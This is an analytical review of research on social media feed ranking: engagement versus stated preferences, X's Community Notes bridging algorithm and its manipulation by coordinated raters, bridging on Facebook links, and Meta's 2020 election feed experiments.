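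To measure alignment, they compared two rankings of the 19 values, one by importance to the user and one by amplification. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders match, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. Users' values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from the accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that X amplified. Epstein and colleagues did the same for what users liked, reposted and replied to over the next 24 hours:

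| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| **Values X amplified** | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| **Values in posts they liked** | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| **Values in posts they reposted** | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| **Values in posts they replied to** | −0.07 | 0.06 |

A second study found the same party gap, although the figure for Republicans was slightly positive, at 0.04.

Epstein and colleagues propose that a feedback loop explains the gap. Democrats see posts that offend their values and reply to argue. The algorithm treats their replies as a sign of interest and shows them more such posts, which they also reply to. Republicans are less affected because more of the content on X already matches their views.

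The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, and the analysis had 961 engagement events with value labels, from 149 people. If replies made up the same share of those events, the figures for replies rest on about 65 replies. The paper also cites a 2023 weight on replies that was up to 27 times the weight on likes. As with the claim about 468 likes, this ratio overstates the influence of replies because they are rarer.

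The gap could also arise without a loop. If X amplified tradition and demoted caring for everybody, anyone who values caring more than tradition would appear misaligned, and Democrats might include more such people. Epstein and colleagues say their mechanism still needs a causal test. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein suggested that X may have more right-wing content, or that Democrats may react differently to posts they dislike, and declined to speculate further.

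The best support for the loop comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who responded to the article by saying that predicted replies had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait. He said that X had since given replies to friends' posts a "15x boost", and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The increase in the August code is only fourfold, and Bier's claim is not a published test, but he had little reason to invent a fault in his own product.

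Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, which goes further than the paper does. In the paper, people mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. Only Democrats' replies favoured posts that conflicted with their values, and only slightly. This suggests that a platform could reduce the mismatch by relying less on replies, without giving up engagement signals altogether.

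### Ranking by what readers say they want

Milli and colleagues used their survey answers to simulate a different feed. They took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and kept the ten that the person most wanted to see. Ties were common with only three possible scores, and a random draw settled them. The preprint, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), gives the full results:

| Difference from the chronological feed, in SDs | Engagement feed | Stated-preference feed |
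|---|---|---|
| **Anger in tweets** | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| **Partisanship** | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| **Hostility towards the opposite side** | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| **Reader's feeling about own side** | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| **Reader's feeling about other side** | −0.17 | −0.10 |

Ranking by stated preference looks much better than ranking by engagement on the first three rows. But readers still felt worse about the other side after seeing it than after the chronological tweets, and the difference between the two ranked feeds on this measure wasn't statistically significant.

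This is because the stated-preference feed favoured the reader's own side. It was less partisan than the engagement feed almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds.

Suppose a Green's feed has four posts that mock Blues and four that mock Greens. If the Green says they don't want the posts that mock Greens and the feed removes them, the number of hostile posts falls by half, but the Green still sees every post that mocks Blues. A platform that tracked total hostility would record a big success, even though the Green would have no more reason to trust a Blue than before. If the feed also drops the civil posts by Blues, the change may even make bridging worse.

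An important limit of this result is that the simulation selected from only about 20 tweets, half of them picked by engagement ranking. People might say yes to civil posts from the other side if the pool contained more of them.

Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile to the opposing side. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing readers' exposure to their own side. The variant seems more promising for bridging than the plain version because it judges content by a criterion beyond what users say they want. But the feed was only simulated, and no one has shown that reading such a feed builds trust.

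### Asking in other ways

People's preference for their own side may depend partly on what they are asked. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to design a news feed for someone else. Each participant chose one of three invented people (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and discussed what values that person's feed should follow. Participants then chose from 15 real Facebook posts and put their choices in order.

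Kim and colleagues compared the feeds participants designed with one that ranked the 15 posts by how much engagement they had received on Facebook. They used a similarity score that gives more weight to agreement near the top of the feed. The designed feeds were less similar to the engagement feed than random feeds were, by 0.67 SD. Participants therefore tended to move popular posts down or leave them out, rather than just ignoring popularity. They also put posts from more trustworthy sources at the top.

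The feeds that participants designed had about as much political variety as the engagement feed, contrary to what Milli and colleagues' simulation would suggest. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that ranking by stated preference need not create echo chambers. That seems too hopeful. Participants were designing a feed for another person, in front of an interviewer, after a conversation about values, and people may be more broad-minded about a stranger's reading than about their own.

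The study also selected participants whose stated preferences differed from their behaviour. In an earlier survey, people had a minute to scroll through a mock feed, then divided ten coins among the types of post they wanted to see. The study kept only those who had engaged with low-quality news but given it one coin or none. Its engagement feed wasn't personalised, so it poorly approximated what Facebook or X would have shown them.

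What people say they want also depends on how much help they get describing it. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people write a description of the feed they wanted on Bluesky. A random half then did an interview with a language model, with questions about the feed's purpose and about cases they might have missed, such as how much sarcasm belongs in a feed of light-hearted humour. The others got similar written instructions but no interview. A system then used the descriptions to build feeds of real posts.

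Of those who had the interview, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the one from their original description, 29% preferred the original, and 23% were neutral. Without the interviewer, people were split almost evenly. This shows that people's first description of what they want to see can be a poor guide to what they will prefer a little later. It isn't evidence against engagement ranking, because the baseline was a feed based on the user's own first description, not an engagement feed.

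A more structured option is to let users choose values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, researchers re-ranked people's own X feeds by the values they had selected from the same list of 19. Across 188 feeds, the average rank correlation between the new order and X's order was only 0.06. This means the two orders were almost unrelated rather than opposed, and errors in the value labels would also push the figure towards zero. The result is therefore limited support for the claim on the project's website that current algorithms "fundamentally do not reflect users' desired values". Participants could tell which feed followed their values 72.6% of the time when they had chosen one value and 61.5% when they had chosen several, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

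Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become "value echo chambers". Bridging would require something more specific, such as favouring posts that express values that people on both sides share. Stanford University reports that the researchers see this as one possible direction.

### From a few answers to a score for every post

YouTube predicts most of its star ratings from a few survey answers. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) describes, step by step, a similar method used in a video feed at Meta.

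Meta first surveyed some users after randomly chosen videos, including ones they had skipped, asking how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts like that one. The survey collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. Because people who answer surveys differ from those who don't, the researchers weighted the answers to match the wider user population on age, region, activity and similar characteristics.

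They then trained a model to predict whether a given user would answer "likely" or "very likely" for a given video. They left out neutral answers because these made the model worse at distinguishing the others. Its inputs were data Meta already had for every user and video, such as predicted likes, past activity, the video's topic and negative feedback. The model can therefore estimate this probability, p, for videos without survey answers.

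Finally, Meta added the prediction to the ranking score:

final score = base score + boost − penalty

A video with a p above 0.76 gets a fixed boost. A video with a p below 0.38 gets a penalty equal to a constant times (0.38 − p). Videos in between keep their base score, so only fairly confident predictions change the ranking. For example, if three videos have a base score of 1, the boost is 0.1 and the constant is 0.5, a video with a p of 0.8 scores 1.1, one with 0.5 stays at 1, and one with 0.3 drops to 0.96.

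In a 14-day A/B test, the new signal reduced reported content by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large. These changes were small but in the direction Meta wanted.

The resulting signal depends partly on engagement, because its inputs include predicted likes and similar numbers. The model mainly learns from the survey which patterns of behaviour go with a positive answer. If a contemptuous post and a thoughtful one produce the same patterns, the model will score them alike.

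A platform could follow the same steps with a question about bridging, such as Milli and colleagues' question about how a tweet made the reader feel towards the other side. A model could then predict the answer for new posts. This predicted signal would be much closer to the goal than a predicted reply. It would still be a heuristic, because the model would be trained on people's reports of how a post affected their feelings, not on the post's actual effect. The predictions would also be too favourable if people hostile to the other side tended to skip the question.

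### Correction or cheap talk?

People who favour stated preferences argue that scrolling is impulsive. A user stops at an insult much as a driver slows down to look at a crash, while a survey lets users say what they want on reflection. Some formal models give users both an impulsive and a considered set of preferences. The opposing view, which has a long tradition in economics, is that what people do is better evidence than what they say. Answering a survey doesn't commit people to anything, so they can claim to want serious journalism and then read celebrity gossip. On this view, a platform that ranks by survey answers gives people a feed that fits how they like to see themselves but that they won't use.

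Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, present evidence for both sides. They asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read various news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to, and trained a model on each kind of answer. They then gave each of 6,488 new people one recommendation, which was the "actual" model's top choice for that person, the "ideal" model's top choice, or a random article. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed.

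As the sceptics expected, more people chose to read the recommended article when the "actual" model picked it (52%) than when the "ideal" model did (40%). Everyone then had to read the article regardless of their choice. Those given the "actual" model's pick enjoyed it more (4.0 against 3.5 on a seven-point scale), but those given the "ideal" model's pick felt better off (3.9 against 3.2) and were more inclined to use the service again (3.5 against 3.3).

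This is good evidence that the two kinds of preference differ and that people see some benefit in the "ideal" kind. It is weaker evidence of how people would respond to a feed. The participants read one article because the study required it, while a user who isn't enjoying a feed can close the app. Saying that you would use a service again is also weak evidence that you will.

Bakhshi and colleagues checked survey answers against behaviour. Adding a person's answer about coming back raised a model's accuracy at predicting whether they would return the next day from 78% to 83%. That answer was therefore informative about behaviour, though a question about returning ought to predict returning. Two better-known questions, whether a video was worth the user's time and whether it matched their interests, added nothing significant. A sceptic of surveys could fairly take this as support. A defender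 could reply that something can be worth your time without bringing you back tomorrow, and that judging survey answers by retention assumes behaviour is what matters.

The argument that stated preferences correct impulses is also weaker for politics. If favouring one's own group is an impulse, asking people to reflect should reduce it. Milli and colleagues cite a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues in which ranking by stated preference showed people less content from their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did. Milli and colleagues found the opposite for political groups. They suggest that people may deliberately prefer their own political side. If so, giving users more time to reflect won't make their feeds more bridging.

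## Data on cross-group approval: Community Notes and Facebook links

Diverse approval, meaning approval by people who usually disagree, is one way to avoid favouring each user's own side, because approval from one side isn't enough. The main system that applies it to observed ratings is X's Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context to them, other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. Meta used X's open-source algorithm to build its own version for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, according to *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026) by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions.

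Community Notes chooses which notes to display and doesn't order a feed. But X publishes both the ratings and the code, so outsiders can check far more of how Community Notes works than they can for any feed.

### How the scorer separates helpfulness from viewpoint

A rating counts as 1 if the rater finds the note helpful, 0.5 if somewhat helpful and 0 if not helpful. The scorer tries to reproduce all the ratings with one formula:

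predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

The rater intercept is how generous a rater generally is. The factors place raters and notes on a line, with raters who judge the same notes alike close together. The scorer works out these positions from the ratings alone, so nobody has to label raters left or right. The product of the two factors is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides. The note intercept is the approval left over after accounting for raters' generosity and viewpoints.

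In an invented example, the overall mean is 0.2 and every rater intercept is 0. The factor is +1 for 80% of raters and −1 for the other 20%.

| | Note intercept | Note factor | Predicted rating at +1 | Predicted rating at −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Note A** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| **Note B** | 0.275 | 0.475 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.76 |

The intercept distinguishes the two notes because it gives both viewpoints equal weight, however many raters hold them. The average rating doesn't, although the minority finds B useless. The midpoint of A's two predictions is 0.7, which is 0.5 above the overall mean. The midpoint of B's is 0.475, which is 0.275 above it. X's threshold is 0.40, so A qualifies and B doesn't.

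To find the intercepts and factors, the scorer minimises the squared errors of its predictions plus a penalty for large values:

total = sum of (actual − predicted)² + 0.15 × sum of squared intercepts + 0.03 × sum of squared factors

The scorer penalises intercepts five times as heavily as factors, so it tends to attribute approval to a note's viewpoint rather than its helpfulness when either could explain it.

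Despite the word "predicted", the note intercept is an observed signal, because it summarises ratings that people have already given.

### The rule in force in late 2026

*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) describes the current conditions. In the core model, a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5. The limit on the factor stops a note with strong support from only one side from passing on a high intercept. Minimums also apply to the number of ratings and to how far helpful ones outnumber unhelpful ones. X recalculates the scores every hour, and a note's status can change until two weeks after it was written.

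The intercept also depends on how many people have rated the note. Laprevotte works out that the penalty acts as though every note began with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness:

note intercept = average surplus × k / (k + 9)

Here k is the number of real ratings, and the surplus is the part of each rating that the overall mean, the rater's generosity and the viewpoint term don't explain. A note with an average surplus of 0.6 has an intercept of 0.32 after ten ratings and 0.41 after twenty, so it crosses the threshold as ratings accumulate, even though its average surplus stays the same.

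As a side effect, a favourable rating can count slightly against a note. Each new rating raises the total surplus the note needs by 0.40, but a favourable rating from somebody who calls nearly every note helpful might add only 0.3.

In March 2025, X revised a delay designed to stop notes from appearing and then vanishing. According to X's documentation, X delays every qualifying note by at least 30 minutes. If a separate model predicts that the note will lose its helpful status, X holds it back for up to 180 minutes to collect more ratings. The model's inputs now also include sudden bursts of ratings and how other notes on the same post have fared.

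In July 2025 X began letting outside developers' AI systems write notes, which human contributors then rate. In November it added another scoring model, the Gaussian scorer, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the core model has evaluated them. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025) links this change to complaints that notes appeared too late.

The 0.40 threshold is therefore still in force, but X can also publish notes that don't meet it. In Laprevotte's approximate reconstruction of the core model, 59% of the notes X published met both of the model's main conditions. X may have published the rest based on other scorers, although errors in the reconstruction must account for some of them.

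### Few notes appear, and they appear late

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors had written 1.85 million notes by January 2025. Of these, 7.9% had helpful status, 4.0% were rated not helpful, and 88.1% needed more ratings. Yet about 60% of all individual ratings were "helpful". Laprevotte's figures imply that X published 10.7% of the notes written between November 2025 and August 2026.

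A low share is partly deliberate, since the rule is supposed to reject notes like B, but it also rejects good notes. The Oversight Board cites a study in which 74% of misleading posts on X that had received an accurate note never displayed it.

Many notes go unpublished for lack of ratings. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 unpublished notes that met every condition of the core model except the intercept threshold. A third had a high enough average surplus but too few ratings. Waiting often doesn't help, because 44% of the older notes in this group received no more ratings from qualified raters after their first day.

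Notes in small languages also get too few ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model on 212.9 million ratings and found that X published 7.8% of notes in Greek, compared with 10.9% of all notes. When they held the number of ratings per note constant, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%, so the gap comes from too few people rating Greek notes rather than from how the formula scores them.

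Estimates of the average delay between a post and its published note range from 26 to nearly 66 hours. By the time people who disagree with each other have read and rated a note, most of the post's audience has already seen the post.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if its ratings are at least as strong on eight measures as those of five notes that X has already published. On past data, this would have added 39% more notes and published the notes common to both systems a median of 0.9 hours sooner. Raters whom X had sampled at random approved of the extra notes about as often as they approved of notes that only X's system published. Their approval rate was 86% for the extra notes, compared with 91% for all of X's published notes. The gain in coverage looks real, but cutting less than an hour from a delay of a day or more won't make notes much timelier.

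### What the notes do to misinformation

The published notes seem mostly accurate. Medical professionals judged 98% of a set of notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, according to Laprevotte's review of the research, and other studies found that notes agree with professional fact-checkers much more often than they disagree. Accuracy on vaccines may not carry over to subjects where the facts are less settled.

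*Birdwatch (2022)* introduced the algorithm under the programme's original name and compared it with a baseline without bridging. In its survey data, people of different political affiliations more consistently found notes helpful if the bridging algorithm, rather than the baseline, had selected them. This supports the algorithm as a way of finding broad approval, though it was built for that purpose.

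Three studies that Laprevotte cites found that notes also reduce reposts of misleading posts, by between 45% and 62%. But notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has happened. If reposts follow the same timing, and notes reduce only later reposts, a typical note prevents about 9% to 12% of a post's total reposts. That fits with another study in Laprevotte's review, which found that the programme's gradual roll-out did little to reduce overall engagement with misinformation.

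*Rescuing Counterspeech (2024)* argues that a correction is useful only if the people inclined to believe the falsehood take it seriously, and that approval from diverse viewpoints selects for such corrections. The argument is sensible, but the studies of reposts don't test it, because they estimate the effect of attaching a published note. A note like B might have reduced reposts just as much.

### What they do to relations between groups

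There is much less evidence about trust between opposing groups. Some research finds that people trust notes more than bare warning labels, mainly because notes explain what is wrong with the post, but this is trust in fact-checking rather than trust between groups. A Green who reads a convincing note under a Blue politician's post may trust Community Notes more but think less of Blues.

The nearest thing to a test is a rule change. Until the end of February 2022, a note needed a "helpful" rating from at least 84% of its raters, regardless of who they were. X then replaced this rule with the bridging algorithm. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) used data on 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors to compare the months before and after the change.

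Contributors' positions on the line had formed two clear clusters, which became less distinct after the change, as did the positions of the notes. The researchers also built a network of who rated whose notes favourably or unfavourably. Contributors criticised one another more after the change, with the negative share of interactions rising from 32% to 39%. But the criticism followed party lines less closely, and a score for how neatly contributors split into two opposing camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65.

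If the goal allows conflict to continue, this might count as progress. It could also be a by-product of how contributors earn privileges. New contributors must rate notes in line with the eventual consensus before they may write their own, and Bertani and colleagues point out that spotting one obvious flaw in a note is less work than verifying its sources. That would produce more negative ratings without any change in how people feel about each other.

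The study's design can't support the full claim in its title. X changed the rule for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group, and the pool of contributors was growing. The pattern also held among people active in both periods, so a change in membership is a less likely explanation. The study covers contributors, but most people on X only read the notes. It also measured ratings, not feelings towards the other side.

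The rule change also offers evidence on whether people write more bridging material once a system rewards it. A contributor who wants to correct the other side now has to find words that the other side will accept. In the Bertani study, the notes became less polarised, but their average intercept barely moved. Independent evaluators scored 80 notes from after the change higher than 80 from before it (28.8 to 15.5), but with so small a sample the difference could easily be chance.

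Four years later, authors still mostly write notes that favour their own side, though the incentive may have changed what they write. Andreou and Sirivianos found a correlation of 0.54 between an author's position on the main political axis and the position of the notes they write.

### Which disagreement does the line measure?

The Community Notes model represents disagreement between contributors along a single dimension, whichever best explains their ratings. X uses only one dimension to avoid fitting noise. An expert who advised the Oversight Board imagined a country with a serious liberal-conservative divide where contributors rate notes according to their feelings about a football star. The algorithm would then correctly measure and reward agreement between fans and non-fans, even though that divide hardly matters.

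On X the line does roughly correspond to left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one factor is enough by giving every rater and note a second. The second factor improved predictions of held-out ratings, while a third added little. They interpret the second factor as trust in institutions, such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

Suppose one conservative trusts the public health authorities and another doesn't. If both approve of a note about vaccines, they have agreed across a real divide, but the scorer gives their agreement little weight because they have the same position on a left-right line.

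Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second axis, and 11.7% of those that caused the most. This doesn't prove that X is suppressing good notes, because the divisive ones also had low intercepts in the two-factor model, so some may just be less helpful. And if the aim is to bridge the second divide too, X shouldn't publish notes that split people on it. But with only one axis, X can't distinguish a note that splits people over institutions from one that everybody finds mediocre.

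### Ratings people give for other reasons

Every observed signal depends on people rating in good faith. *Auditing the Auditors (2026)* proves that, with enough raters and notes, fitting the model recovers the true intercepts if contributors report what they privately think. But contributors who need to match the consensus to keep writing notes may instead rate as they expect others to rate, which would make approval look broader than it is.

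Some Community Notes raters vote as they are told to. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note that corrected an unfounded story about Jacqueline Kennedy and drugs. The note reached helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the story then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and after about a day the note lost its status. The timing suggests that the appeal may have caused this, although notes also lose their status for ordinary reasons. Researchers at the Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals from this Telegram channel and one other.

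Bridging makes crude vote-stuffing harder, because votes from one side carry little weight. But Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, found that coordinated accounts could still create false agreement between viewpoints. They estimated that fewer than ten ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the core model's threshold. X has since added defences against this.

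Suppressing notes appears to be easier for attackers than getting them published. In Laprevotte's simulation, up to five established accounts could get 4% of pending notes published but could remove 66% of published ones. The simulation leaves out X's other protections, so the true figures should be lower, but the imbalance makes sense because publication requires agreement, which a few objectors can block.

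### Seventy million links on Facebook

Community Notes all serve the same purpose, whereas a feed has to compare unrelated posts. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues examined what happens when such a mixture is ranked by bridging. They used a dataset of 70 million links shared on Facebook and ranked links highly if people who would normally disagree with each other valued them.

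This simple version of bridging could improve the quality of the top-ranked sources. That fits earlier research on Americans' browsing, in which experts tended to give better reliability ratings to news sites with politically mixed audiences. A site that mostly attacks one party will rarely please that party's supporters.

The same ranking could also push down links about controversial topics. For example, suppose a system scores each link by the lower of its approval among Greens and its approval among Blues.

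| Link | Greens who approve | Blues who approve | Score | Overall rank | Rank within topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Excellent recipe** | 40% | 38% | 38 | 1 | 1 |
| **Mediocre recipe** | 26% | 25% | 25 | 2 | 2 |
| **Fair-minded article on immigration** | 20% | 18% | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| **One-sided article on immigration** | 35% | 2% | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The ranking rightly puts the fair-minded immigration article far above the one-sided one. But it puts a mediocre recipe above both, because almost nothing about immigration can please Greens and Blues as much as a recipe does. If the feed has room for only two links, it shows two recipes and leaves out the fair-minded article, which is the most likely to help people understand each other.

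"Censors" is a strong word for this, since a ranking deletes nothing, but almost no one will see a link in five-thousandth place. Part of the gain in source quality could also come from showing fewer political links rather than better-sourced ones, because recipes and science stories often come from reputable publishers.

Milli, Thorburn and colleagues suggest that a platform take topics into account when bridging if it wants to keep every topic represented. The simplest way is to rank links within each topic and then fill the feed from the top of each list. In the example, a feed with one place for food and one for immigration would show the excellent recipe and the fair-minded article.

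The platform then has to decide how much of the feed each topic gets, which bridging scores can't determine. It also has to choose how broad the topics are. If "politics" is one topic, a cheerful item about a mayor's dog outranks everything on immigration. If the topics are too narrow, each link is the best in its own topic and the ranking has no effect. Sometimes the best link on a topic still insults half its readers.

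Facebook's own comment tests avoided the problem without topic labels, because comments under one post are mostly about the same thing. This may be one reason the tests went well. According to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024), the changes also raised views of comments by 0.69%.

Community Notes has a similar problem, since notes on every topic face the same main threshold. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covers 13 countries and, according to Andreou and Sirivianos, found too little moderation of polarising content around recent elections.

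Ranking within topics is a less obvious remedy for Community Notes than for a feed. A feed has to show something, so it can show the best article on immigration, but a misleading post can go without a note. Lowering the threshold for immigration would mean publishing notes that one side considers unfair. It would be safer to try more raters first, or a model with a second dimension of disagreement.

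### Bland content

Posts can also earn diverse approval by giving nobody a reason to object. Poynter (2024) looked at notes from the days around the 2024 American election. In the sample, the posts with the most notes were about celebrity endorsements, which are easy to check and not very contentious. Forty-one notes were on spam about X turning its like button into a ballot box. Hundreds of checkable claims about election integrity, some with millions of views, had no note. This partly reflects what contributors chose to write about, so the publication rule doesn't fully explain it.

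Community Notes has some protection against blandness because raters say whether a note is helpful, and a pleasant note that corrects nothing shouldn't score well. People can like a post without judging whether it is helpful, so animal videos can still do well in a feed that ranks on cross-party likes.

Ranking posts within topics removes animal videos from the politics list but leaves the platitudes. "Everyone should vote" will please more people on both sides than a careful argument about voter identification. The language-model version that Stray and colleagues tested requires posts to be valuable as well as engaging. This excludes platitudes better than counting likes does, provided that the model can distinguish a valuable post from an agreeable one.

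A feed ranker could also combine diverse approval with a measure of how much a post engages with the disagreement, such as whether it explains a position the other side holds. Designers would need to set the weight on that measure carefully, since too much weight brings back the quarrels.

### An observed signal, and still a heuristic

Diverse approval remains a heuristic for bridging even in Community Notes, its best-documented form. The hundreds of millions of real ratings there don't measure whether seeing a note made anyone trust the other side more.

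An experiment could test whether a note's intercept affects how readers feel about the other party. Researchers would take pairs of notes like A and B, with the same average approval but different intercepts, attached to similar posts. They would randomly assign readers from both sides to see one note, the other, or none, and later ask them all how they feel about the other party. X already has much of what it would need to run this experiment. It first showed the Gaussian scorer's notes to a random test group, as it announced at the time, and it asked that group for feedback.

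## Experiments that switch off engagement ranking or one of its features

If ranking by predicted engagement makes people dislike the other party, users randomly assigned to a feed without it should end up a little less hostile than users who keep it. Researchers have tested this on Facebook, Instagram and X, with thousands of people over several weeks or months. None of the trials found a change in affective polarization, and people still disagree about how far these results rule out an effect.

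### Three altered feeds on Facebook

In the largest trials, 17 academics worked with researchers at Meta around the 2020 American election. From 24 September to 23 December, they randomly assigned volunteers either the usual feed or an altered one. One altered feed, which they also tested on Instagram, showed the newest posts first. Another left out all reshared posts. The third gave a lower rank to posts from like-minded sources, meaning friends, pages and groups whose politics Meta's software judged to match the user's.

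Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) gives rounded sample sizes for the first two trials, and *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the third. Most of the other figures below come from the research team's press release, in Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*, and from Prithvi Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). In the usual feed, 53.7% of posts came from like-minded sources and 20.7% from sources on the other political side.

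| | Newest posts first | No reshares | Fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Facebook users, both groups** | about 23,000 | about 23,000 | 23,377 |
| **Time on Facebook** | −21% | −5% | no significant change |
| **Political content** | +15% | nearly −20% | slightly lower |
| **Content from untrustworthy sources** | +69% | −31% | −28% |
| **Share from like-minded sources** | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
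| **Share from the other side** | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |

In the third trial, the figure for untrustworthy sources covers only those that Facebook had identified as repeatedly posting misinformation.

On Facebook, the chronological feed had far more untrustworthy content than the engagement-ranked feed but 43% fewer uncivil posts. On Instagram, untrustworthy content rose by 22% and incivility didn't fall.

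The second trial removed reshares, which had worried Facebook's own staff, from participants' feeds. Political news fell from 6.2% of the feed to 2.5%, and participants ended up knowing slightly less about the news. Andrew Guess, the lead author, told Princeton SPIA that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so removing all of it leaves people less informed.

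The third trial came close to testing exposure diversity, the bridging signal that Ovadya and Thorburn trust least. On average, people with the altered feed saw about 71 posts a day from the other side, compared with 55 for people with the usual feed. They also saw about 23 more posts a day from sources with no clear leaning. They saw fewer like-minded posts but were more likely to react to those they saw.

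None of the three changes significantly affected affective polarization. Cunningham (2023) puts the margin of error at about ±0.03 SD. Eckles (2023), in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, reports that the interval for the feed without reshares ran from a fall of 0.005 SD to a rise of 0.030 SD. He had predicted a fall of 0.02 SD. Nyhan and colleagues also checked whether their change affected some kinds of people more than others, and none of their 272 subgroup estimates was significant.

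Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the studies showed "little evidence" that social media causes harmful affective polarization. Andrew Lensen, a computer scientist quoted by Scimex, objected that the studies showed only that changing the algorithm for a few months was unlikely to change attitudes. Lensen is right, because everyone in these three trials kept using social media.

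### A comparison feed that changed midway

Around the election, Facebook made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. So for part of the chronological trial, the comparison group didn't have Facebook's normal feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the paper on that trial didn't report the changes. Using a separate dataset of news links, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that began on election day, 3 November, and covered roughly the second half of the trial.

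They argue that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does. The objection is serious, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The ranked feed had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. Even if the emergency changes had lasted for the whole trial and cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24%, the ordinary ranked feed would still have had about 22% less than the chronological feed.

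The emergency changes' effect on the polarization result is less clear. If they made the ranked feed calmer than usual, the trial could have missed a benefit of switching away from the normal ranked feed. The other two trials are less exposed to this problem because both groups in each kept Facebook's ranking, so the emergency changes presumably applied to both. But the changes may have reduced the amount of divisive material that the altered feeds could remove.

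Guess and his co-authors acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. This caution is sensible, but readers couldn't learn from it that Facebook's system changed during the trial. Bagchi and colleagues add that platforms don't have to register such changes, so a company could improve its algorithm while it knows researchers are studying it.

The academics have also faced the broader charge that Meta had too much control over the research. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it couldn't block publication. According to Iyer, Michael Wagner, whom the project asked to assess the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting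 past work*, reject the claim that researchers gave industry partners control over the coding of variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that relying on a platform's classifiers makes findings hard to replicate.

The argument about classifiers matters most for the figures on content, because Meta used software to classify sources as like-minded. The polarization results are less vulnerable to it because they come from survey answers.

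### Weeks of treatment, years of use

In UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023), the project's leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, say they don't know why attitudes stayed the same. They suggest that the trials may have been too short, and also mention that the platforms have existed for a long time and that people have other sources of information.

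Cunningham estimates that people answered the polarization questions after about a month and a half of treatment on average. In the like-minded trial, the surveys ran in November and December, so some answers came after nearly three months. Both periods are short compared with the years that most participants had probably spent on Facebook. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* adds that people's views on things they consider important are fairly stable, and that temporarily changing one source of information often has no measurable effect on those views.

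Some effects of ranking may also take months to develop. Based partly on earlier tests, Eckles had expected the chronological feed to reduce time on Facebook by 8%, but it fell by 21%. He suspects a feedback loop in which people who log in less also post less, get fewer likes and comments, and then log in even less. Attitudes could change gradually too, though Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect of their altered feed depended on how long someone had used Facebook.

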